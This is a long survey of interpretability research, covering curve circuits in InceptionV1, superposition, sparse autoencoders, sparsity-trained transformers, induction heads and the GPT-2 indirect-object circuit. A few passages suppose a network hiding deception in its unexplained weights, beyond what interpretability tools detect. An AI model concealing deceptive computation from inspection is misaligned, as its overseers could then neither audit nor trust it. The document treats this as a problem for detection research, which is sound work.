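The team's most demanding test was to build a circuit rather than damage one. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes artificial curve detectors that Olah made and Cammarata extended. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending with the curve detectors. According to Shah, the author who chose the values did so without looking at the original network. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, far too many to set one at a time, but the program could set them because the neurons in each family are rotated copies of one another.

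The team then showed drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations to both the artificial detectors and InceptionV1's own. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the originals. This is much stronger evidence than an explanation of existing weights, because a program built on a mistaken account of curve detection would probably not detect curves.

The copy was incomplete, though. Shah noted that it did not handle varied colours and textures as the original did, and drawn curves are an easy test of that ability. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that putting the hand-coded neurons into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. He gave no figure, and the same list includes the question of how much performance a hand-coded version can recover, especially if it also handles colour. The experiment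 therefore shows that the team had found a curve-detecting algorithm that closely resembles the network's own, but not how much of the network's behaviour depends on what the copy left out.

Nanda also suggested testing the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. Researchers identify which parts of a network's activity should not matter if their explanation is right, replace them with activity from other inputs, and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Nanda expected this to be difficult with images, because precisely controlled variations of a photograph are hard to make.

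### Small weights and deep networks

Some of what the copy left out may be in the small weights. Every neuron the team studied had a few strong connections that fitted the proposed account and a long tail of weak ones that nobody had explained. Voss and colleagues did not know how much these weak connections contributed, but thought they could be important. A thousand weak connections can together outweigh one strong one. Networks trained to have few connections might avoid the problem, but Voss and colleagues considered it speculative to apply lessons from them to ordinary networks.

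Readers of *Zoom In* discussed the same worry online in 2020. One feared that researchers would get very good at telling stories about 95 per cent of a network's weights while missing something important, such as deception, in the other 5 per cent. A reply proposed rebuilding the network from the 95 per cent alone and measuring how much performance it lost. A large loss would mean that the researchers had understood less than they thought. The handwritten curve detectors come close to that test for one family of neurons, and their loss of tolerance to colour and texture was not trivial. Another participant argued that something as substantial as deception would probably not be in the remaining 5 per cent unless the network was actively hiding it. Others were less sure, because image classifiers already rely on patterns that people cannot see, though nobody hid them.

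The choice of circuits also limits what the evidence can support. The team chose curve detectors partly because they are only a few layers from the input, which let it trace every connection back to the pixels, and partly because artificial curves are easy to draw. It had no comparable reconstruction of the dog-head circuit or anything else in the later layers.

Another objection in the same discussion concerned residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing what came before. These networks can be extremely deep and work very well, which to the objector looked like a continuous "massaging" of the data rather than a series of steps that a human could follow. If each layer does only a little, there may be no distinct point at which curves become a head.

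Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in a residual network, ResNetV2-50, but that answers only part of the objection, because a network can contain a familiar neuron and still compute it in an unfamiliar way. Nanda still listed residual networks as an open problem. Since then, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) has examined how one such network recognizes things regardless of their size, but that network has only 18 layers, and the objection was about deep networks.

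Better evidence comes from vision transformers, which also have a residual stream and are built quite differently from InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced how one of them forms a feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which combines with more line detectors to form the more complex one. The paper notes that this closely resembles the circuit in InceptionV1. The same model has features for positions in the image, and sharp ones in the first layer combine into broader ones in the next. So a model with a residual stream can still have readable steps. But these examples come from the model's early layers, and the later layers could still mostly make gradual adjustments.

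### Letting an algorithm find the circuit

The circuits team found its circuits by inspection. Later researchers have mostly used algorithms to select the relevant weights, often by pruning. When pruning, they choose a unit and a set of images, then remove as many connections as they can while preserving the unit's responses to those images. The remaining connections are the circuit.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applied this to a unit that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. The algorithm extracted two separable circuits, one for the terriers and one for the cylinders. As a control, the researchers mixed the images, split them randomly into two halves and extracted a circuit for each half. These circuits largely coincided, so the earlier separation reflected the content of the images, not just the method.

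The same paper examined a unit that detects circles. Arcs at different rotations depended on distinct sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared one set. This agrees well with the account of InceptionV1's curve detectors, each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation across a wide range of radii. An algorithm found this pattern without anyone first labelling the neurons.

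Pruning also works for whole categories, but the results are harder to interpret. Andrade (2025) extracted circuits for categories and tested them on new images, scoring how well each circuit could replace the full network. On average, the circuits kept 90.9 per cent of the full network's score at a sparsity of 45.3 per cent. If sparsity has its usual meaning here, pruning removed a little under half of the connections, which leaves circuits too large for a person to read.

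*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports much smaller circuits, with the median one needing only 5 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score. Moderate pruning often improved the score, to a median peak of 188 per cent of the original with 13.3 per cent of the connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the competition. If so, a pruned circuit that outscores the full network is a poor description of how that network behaves. The overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, so some categories have nearly separate circuits and others share almost all of theirs.

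*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested more directly whether an extracted circuit works by itself. The researchers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They kept only the features in a circuit and disabled everything else with random noise. The circuit did about as badly as a random set of features of the same size. They then restored the other features in order of how active they were. Restoring 3 per cent of them brought the model's output back to about 50 per cent of its original strength, and restoring 4 per cent brought it back to 98 per cent.

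So the method had identified some features involved in the computation but missed others that were necessary for it. The missing features may do general work that every circuit needs. The handwritten curve detectors worked when the team built them from scratch, a test that this circuit failed. Automatic extraction has made circuits much faster to find, but a list of important connections is far from enough for someone to rebuild the function.

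Even the account of the curve detectors, the best understood case, has needed revision. The team had noticed gaps in the orientations that the ten neurons covered, and attributed them partly to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of these directions closely matched the known neurons, and others detected curves at orientations that no single neuron covered.

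*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that even these additional detectors divide a continuous circle of orientations into slices, each with its own direction. Its method learns small groups of directions, called blocks, and a single block covered every orientation. The block also contained patterns that repeat every 180 or 120 degrees. According to the paper, the 180-degree pattern explains why some of the families that Olah and colleagues described respond the same way to a shape when it is rotated by 180 degrees. This doesn't contradict the algorithm that the team read from the weights, but it suggests that the ten separate neurons were a convenient way to divide up the curves and may not be the units the network uses to represent them.

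## Neurons with several meanings, and the attempts to separate them

Each of the ten curve detectors responds to curves, but many other neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. The usual example is 4e:55, a neuron in one of the later layers that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against the neuron detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and conceded from the start that they were a major challenge for the programme.

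Neurons with several meanings make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings. Training may have made that weight positive because one pair matters, say wheels and cars, but the other 24 pairs share the same weight. Nobody can tell from the weight alone which pair matters. Olah's plan required understanding the neurons at both ends of every weight, so a single polysemantic neuron made all its connections hard to interpret.

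A circuit for cars suggested how the mixing arises. The car detector in mixed4c responds mainly to cars. The next layer has no equivalent neuron and spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network therefore mixed cars and dogs after it had already separated them. Olah and his co-authors called this superposition and thought it freed neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

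In 2020 the circuits researchers hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, or to train networks whose neurons never mix features. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since worked on these ideas for years, almost always with language models.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

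d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The activations of the two neurons, which can be negative in this example, are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later neuron reads feature 1 by taking the dot product of the activations with d₁ and applying ReLU. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is cos 120° = −0.5.

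| Features present | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the false readings on the other two are negative and ReLU sets them to zero, so two neurons can represent three features without error. When two are present, each halves the other's reading. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is present.

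Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each one is present half the time, independently of the others, 57 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent do. Larger layers have room for far more features. A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

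That arrangement was drawn by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, investigated whether training would find such arrangements by itself. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and Olah was among them. Their network squeezes a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction the network gives to feature i. In the artificial data each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

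L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The researchers gave the network five features of varying importance and two dimensions in which to represent them. When every feature was always present, the network learned the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

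The mathematics for inputs with exactly one active feature, set to 1, explains the difference. The loss is then

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, the false readings on features that are absent. ReLU sets it to zero wherever the dot product is negative, so the triangle adds nothing to the loss on such inputs. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and would give a false reading of about +0.31. The network removes this false reading with a negative constant b and lengthens its directions to make up for the amount b subtracts from the true reading.

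An even smaller case, with two features and one dimension, shows why superposition depends on how rare the features are. The network can drop one feature, or it can store one as +1 and the other as −1. Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature appears, while storing both causes error only when they appear together. If each is present with probability p, the error from dropping one grows with p and the error from storing both grows with p², so superposition gives the lower error once p is small enough. Elhage and colleagues found that the network switched abruptly from one solution to the other, like a phase change in physics. This encouraged them, because it meant that superposition might disappear completely under some conditions.

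In another experiment, they had a network with 40 neurons compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron handled one. As features became rarer, each neuron handled more of them. At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron all correspond to one meaning, while the weaker ones have a mix of meanings. Researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models, and it is another reason to distrust a page of top-activating examples.

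The theory also fits the awkward fact that the proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. Features in later layers are more specific and so rarer. Far fewer places in a picture contain a floppy ear than an edge. If this is the reason, the neurons that the Clarity team had left for later were disproportionately the ones its method could not handle, and more work with the same method would not have finished the reverse engineering. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their toy results carried over to real networks. The theory's agreement with what people had already noticed is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, and nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare with.

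### Unfolding a network with sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues expected both remedies from 2020 to be difficult in any competitive model. A network without superposition would need several times as many neurons to perform as well. Unfolding doesn't affect the network's performance but requires an enormous search. For a large language model, they imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. Researchers would have to break it down into perhaps a thousand times as many directions as there were neurons, without knowing the right number in advance.

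The tool that researchers settled on for this search is the sparse autoencoder. It expands a layer's activations x into a much longer list of feature activations fᵢ and rebuilds x from that list:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ),

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the w, c, d and b to minimize the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

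The squared term measures how badly the copy fits, and the other term adds a penalty for every active feature, so the total is lowest when a few well-chosen features account for each x. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ long. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Researchers hope the resulting features will make sense to people, but the formula doesn't measure this, so they have to check it afterwards.

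*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed demonstration of using autoencoders to separate these meanings. The team studied about the smallest language model whose neurons have several meanings, a transformer (the architecture of current language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion samples of the layer's activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

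One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text are Arabic, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, and when they held it at its maximum, the model became more likely to produce Arabic script. No single neuron responds to Arabic in this way. The closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Anyone studying this model neuron by neuron, as the Clarity team had studied InceptionV1, would have missed the feature.

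As a broader check, a member of the team scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw samples from the whole range of activations, not only the top examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A single judge who is also an author is weak evidence, but automatic tests also favoured the features. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote explanations of features and neurons, then used them to guess which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing at random would give 50.

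An autoencoder might find patterns that come from the text rather than the model. The researchers tested this by shuffling the model's weights and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. It still found features, but many of them each responded to a single token, and the team could not make much sense of the others. The tests on the Arabic feature are stronger evidence that the feature belongs to the model, because the autoencoder was not trained on what the model does with its activations and so could not have fitted those effects.

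Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had reached similar results independently. The main remaining doubt was whether the method would work on larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

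The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other bridges and tourist sights. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features were more abstract, such as those that respond to both insecure code and general discussion of security holes. These are closer to what Olah had hoped to find in the late layers of a vision model than anything that had been found in the neurons of a language model. But Templeton and colleagues chose the features they highlighted because they had simple interpretations, and used another Claude model to judge how well the text matched those interpretations.

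The larger autoencoders also wasted much of their capacity on dead features, which never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. By that count the largest had roughly 12 million working features and the middle one 2.7 million, so the largest was eight times the size but had only a little over four times as many working features. Some of the dead features may merely be rare, since a feature for something that occurs once in a hundred million tokens would probably not activate in the sample either.

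### Back to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton also applied the method to the network where the problem first came up, training autoencoders on the same five early layers that Olah had surveyed. Her most striking result was the extra curve detectors, because nobody could have found them by studying neurons one at a time.

She also split up neurons that the original team could not explain. Olah's survey had left neuron 44 of layer conv2d1 uncategorized, but the autoencoder separated it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complicated Gabor filters. It also separated a boundary detector in mixed3b that responded more strongly to fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

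A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations separated less cleanly. The autoencoder found a feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more with a stronger penalty on active features. The feature for both curves grew weaker, and the features for single curves grew stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

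Gorton called the paper a "very early report" and gave selected examples, not a systematic count. The paper also stops at mixed3b, before the layers where polysemantic neurons are most common, so it does not show whether an autoencoder would separate the cats from the cars in 4e:55.

### Training networks that keep features apart

The other hope from 2020 was to avoid the mixture altogether. Anthropic tried this first, with a change to the function that each neuron applies to its input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer with

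SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns the numbers in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest numbers by far the largest shares. The layer then multiplies each number by its share. In a layer of four neurons, if one has an input of 8 and the others have 0, the active neuron keeps almost all of its 8. If all four have an input of 2, each has a share of a quarter and keeps 0.5, so the total falls from 8 to 2. A feature spread over several neurons therefore comes out much weaker than a feature that occupies one.

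The function penalizes superposition, but by itself it made the models perform worse, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. The researchers restored the performance by adding a normalization step, which rescales the layer's output. In blinded tests, the proportion of neurons for which a person could quickly find a plausible meaning then rose from 35 to 60 per cent. *Softmax Linear Units* describes this gain as coming at "little to no cost". But rescaling also strengthens weak, spread-out signals, and the team suspected that this let the model keep representing other features in superposition despite the penalty. Somebody who looked only at the newly readable neurons could therefore wrongly think they understood the whole layer.

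Anthropic went on to try much harsher constraints, up to models in which only one neuron of a layer could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, since a feature can't be spread over several neurons if only one may fire. The neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. The usual measure of error for language models, cross-entropy, works out as follows:

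- If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and has to choose among three tokens in the rest. The loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82.
- If it fires for A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that a language model will generally do better by representing many features ambiguously than a few cleanly, and that trying to train a model whose neurons each have one meaning was "non-viable". Olah and colleagues had therefore found only part of the cause in 2020, because superposition produces polysemantic neurons but removing it does not guarantee neurons with one meaning. The same argument does not apply to a sparse autoencoder, which trains on squared error rather than cross-entropy.

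In November 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao returned to the idea, but they limited how many connections a neuron could have rather than how many neurons could be active. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, in the most extreme cases all but about one in a thousand. A neuron with few inputs and outputs can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

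The researchers then pruned each model to the parts it needed for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For that task, the model uses one neuron to detect quotation marks, another to tell single from double, and one attention channel to copy the answer to the end of the string. This is about as close as anyone has come to matching, in a language model, the standard of the handwritten curve detectors, where a person can follow every step. The circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal accuracy.

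At a fixed size, a model with fewer non-zero weights is easier to read but predicts text less well. Larger models ease that trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny for a language model. The team estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, partly because scattered zeros do little to speed up current chips. That makes the method impractical for commercial models. The researchers suggested using sparse models to study particular behaviours, and described early attempts to link one to an existing ordinary model so that the readable network could help to explain the other.

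In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had described a possible way to avoid the extra computation. Computation limits a model in practice, and the number of neurons matters only because each neuron normally requires the same amount whether or not it is active. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons form blocks and only a few blocks run on any given token, so the model can have many more neurons for the same computation. If idle neurons required no computation, a network could split each polysemantic neuron into several pure ones without extra computation. Elhage and colleagues thought mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, but didn't claim that they would have none. The single-neuron example is a reason for caution here too, because it doesn't depend on how much computation a neuron requires.

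### What the autoencoders leave out

An autoencoder's features copy a layer's activations incompletely. In Bricken's small model, the researchers replaced the activations with the copy and measured how much worse the predictions became. A copy made from 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the predictions, and one made from 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent. The researchers warned against reading these percentages as the share of the model they understood, because the remainder probably consists of a long tail of rare features, and each further gain requires more of them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the copies accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

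In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and measured the loss in terms of training compute. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The debate about *Zoom In* was mainly about whether something dangerous could hide in the unexplained 5 per cent of a network, and autoencoders clearly leave more than that unexplained.

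It is also uncertain whether the features are the right units. In the small model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features it had three, and with 16,384 it had many. One of the three seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues call the increase feature splitting and take it as a sign that a small dictionary of features summarizes a larger one. On that view, the exact number of features hardly matters. But it matters to anyone who wants a complete list, because larger autoencoders keep producing more features, with no obvious end.

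Splitting can also leave a general feature that misses some of the cases it should cover. David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it feature absorption. An autoencoder may learn a feature for words that begin with S that works on nearly all of them but fails on a few particular words. Those words have their own features, which carry the information about the first letter instead. The training objective rewards this because it favors fewer active features. A person who checks the general feature on examples would find it convincing and have no warning of the exceptions, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to detect deception or malice.

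In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether autoencoders help with a practical job, recognizing harmful intent in what users ask a language model. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a single direction in the model's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. Probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. Classifiers built from autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Training an autoencoder on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team had been among the main developers of autoencoders, but it decided to give them a lower priority.

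Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied later that year that such tests measure the wrong thing. If a concept is known and has labelled examples, one can fit a direction to it, and there is no reason to expect an unsupervised method to do better. They argued that autoencoders are useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, such as the Arabic feature and the third base64 feature. The circuits researchers also wanted their method to make discoveries. The reply is fair, but it falls short of their original hope, which was to find the components of the network's own computation. A component that tracks its concept less well than a simple probe is at best an approximate one.

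Even if researchers found perfect features, the weights between them would still be hard to interpret. When two directions overlap, anything that reads one also picks up some of the other, as in the triangle. Part of the connection between two features is therefore useful, and part exists only because the features share space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the useless part interference weights. They have come to regard these weights as a central obstacle to any general account of how a model works, and say they turned to attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid them. This is a milder form of the trouble with the 25 connections, because researchers can now name what is at both ends of a connection but still not know whether the connection means anything.

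By 2026 some researchers were questioning whether autoencoders had been necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. This approach, which is close to how the Clarity team originally worked, would avoid both training an autoencoder and the errors in its reconstruction. But a shorter list of neurons is easier to study only if someone can say what each neuron does. In Bricken's one-layer model the typical neuron had no discernible meaning, and a small circuit of such neurons would still have 25 possible readings for many of its connections.

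## Circuit analysis in language models

In 2021, listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast asked whether circuits research would carry over from images to text. Olah, who had only just started working on language models, saw no fundamental reason why it shouldn't. His group had already reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits involved in how a model picks up patterns from the text it is given, and so far this had seemed "quite easy". He thought it reasonable for others to stay sceptical until somebody demonstrated more. He expected to find features in ordinary neurons, as in InceptionV1. But language models also contain attention heads, which are very unlike anything in InceptionV1, and the concept of a circuit would have to be broadened to include them.

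### What attention changes

In a transformer, every token has its own residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. The attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. The MLP layers process each token separately and contain neurons much like InceptionV1's.

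If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, a head adds the following to the stream at position i:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

W_V and W_O are fixed matrices, which determine what the head picks up at one token and how it writes this at another. Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. It comes from a score for each pair of positions,

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ),

which softmax turns into these shares. Only positions up to i count, because the model has to predict what comes next.

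In InceptionV1, the weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is the same for every photograph. In a transformer, the effect of a feature at one token on a feature at another depends on a fixed number multiplied by Aᵢⱼ, the attention between the two tokens, which the model recomputes for every text. Two features may be strongly connected in one sentence and barely connected in the next, so a table of fixed weights cannot list the connections between tokens. The weights do contain the rule that produces these connections, but its result depends on the contents of both tokens.

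In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split each attention head into two parts. The QK circuit, formed by W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, formed by W_O and W_V, determines what it moves from there. They also described running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. If the model has only attention layers, its output in the second run is a linear function of the tokens, which is easy to decompose, but the frozen patterns are specific to one text.

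The residual stream makes direct links between layers easier to measure. Each layer only adds to the stream, so any later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, and multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives the strength of the direct link. Elhage and colleagues called the results virtual weights. They resemble the expanded weights that the Clarity team calculated for InceptionV1, except that the direct path contains no ReLU.

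But the residual stream itself has no neurons. If someone rotated its axes and adjusted the surrounding matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The stream also carries output from far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the ratio has reached 100 to 1.

### Small models, read from their weights

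Elhage and colleagues started with models of at most two layers and left out MLP layers because they had had much less success understanding them. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, had 96 layers and used both attention and MLPs.

A model with no attention layer can predict the next token only from the current one. Multiplying its embedding and unembedding matrices shows which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds patterns of three tokens, which the researchers called skip-trigrams. If "keep" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "in", a head can attend back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and the OV circuit determines how much attending to "keep" favours "mind". Researchers can read both from the weights without running the model.

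With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues read the largest entries and looked for ways to summarize the rest. They used the eigenvalues of the OV matrices to judge that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own probability, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues is copying, at least on average. They acknowledged that this measure can mislead, since a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of particular tokens it attends to.

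The tables also explained a fault. A head's effect on a skip-trigram is roughly a product,

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c),

where a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the prediction. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". From outside, such a mistake would look baffling. The researchers often found errors of this kind in the weights, though they did not measure how much these errors cost the model.

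"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" qualifies the claim that the team fully understood a one-layer model. They thought they understood it only in the way that one understands a giant linear regression, where no mystery remains about the algorithm but nobody could hold all of it in their head. By removing every neuron from the model, the team came closer to the complete account that Olah wanted of InceptionV1 than any other work on language models has.

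### Continuing a repeated sequence

With a second attention layer, heads can build on what earlier heads have written. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models use this to form what they called induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred. Suppose the text so far consists of seven tokens that make no sense together:

plum gate seven frog plum gate seven

Knowledge of English is no help here, but a model with induction heads predicts "frog". It takes two heads:

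1. A head in the first layer attends from every token to the one before it, and records that token in the residual stream. Position 4 now contains "frog" and also the information that "seven" came just before.
2. At position 7, a head in the second layer compares the current token, "seven", with these records. Position 4 matches, so it gets a high score. The head attends to it and copies "frog" into the prediction.

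If the score is 5 for position 4 and 0 for the other six positions, position 4 receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 6), or 96 per cent, of the attention. The same pair of heads would have predicted the two tokens before it:

| Current token | Position with a matching record | Token copied |
|---|---|---|
| plum (position 5) | 2 | gate |
| gate (position 6) | 3 | seven |
| seven (position 7) | 4 | frog |

A single layer cannot do this in general. Its score for "frog" depends only on the two tokens and their positions, and "frog" does not yet carry any information about its neighbour. The two-layer rule works for any tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training. Like the curve circuit, it is an algorithm that researchers can find in the weights and that applies to every input.

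Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed this up in 2022 in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. To gauge how much a model gains from context, they measured how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, models with two or more layers suddenly improved on this measure, and induction heads appeared in the same short period. One-layer models showed this sudden improvement only when the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to match a token with its predecessor.

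When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models, most of the benefit from context disappeared. For larger models, their evidence was mainly that the heads and the benefit appeared at about the same time. This is weaker evidence, because other things may have developed in the same period. Some heads in the larger models also did more than copy. For example, some attended to the matching place in a translation of the same passage. The simple rule about repeated tokens may therefore describe only part of what such a head does.

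### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) extended circuit analysis to a model that had not been simplified for the purpose. Kevin Wang and colleagues, working with Redwood Research, studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They gave it incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

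Their main technique was to replace a head's activity with its activity on a different sentence, but only along one chosen path to a later component, and see how far the score difference fell. Starting at the output, they worked backwards:

- Name mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to a name and copy it. They mostly attend to "Mary".
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer them away from "John", by changing what the name movers attend to.
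- Duplicate token heads supply the reason, by detecting that "John" has occurred twice. Induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them supply the same information by a second route.

The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. With the other heads fixed at their average activity, it kept 87 per cent of the full model's score difference. Unlike the account of the curve circuit, this one came from experiments with activations over a family of similar sentences, not from the weights. The team left the MLP layers in place and did not explain most of what they do.

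Two of the groups were unexpected. The heads in one work against the right answer by lowering the score of the name they attend to. The other is the largest group in the circuit, with eight heads that do little until researchers disable the name movers, and then take over much of their job. This is a problem for testing circuits by deletion, as the Clarity team did with the dog-head detector, because removing a part may do little damage even if it matters a great deal in normal operation.

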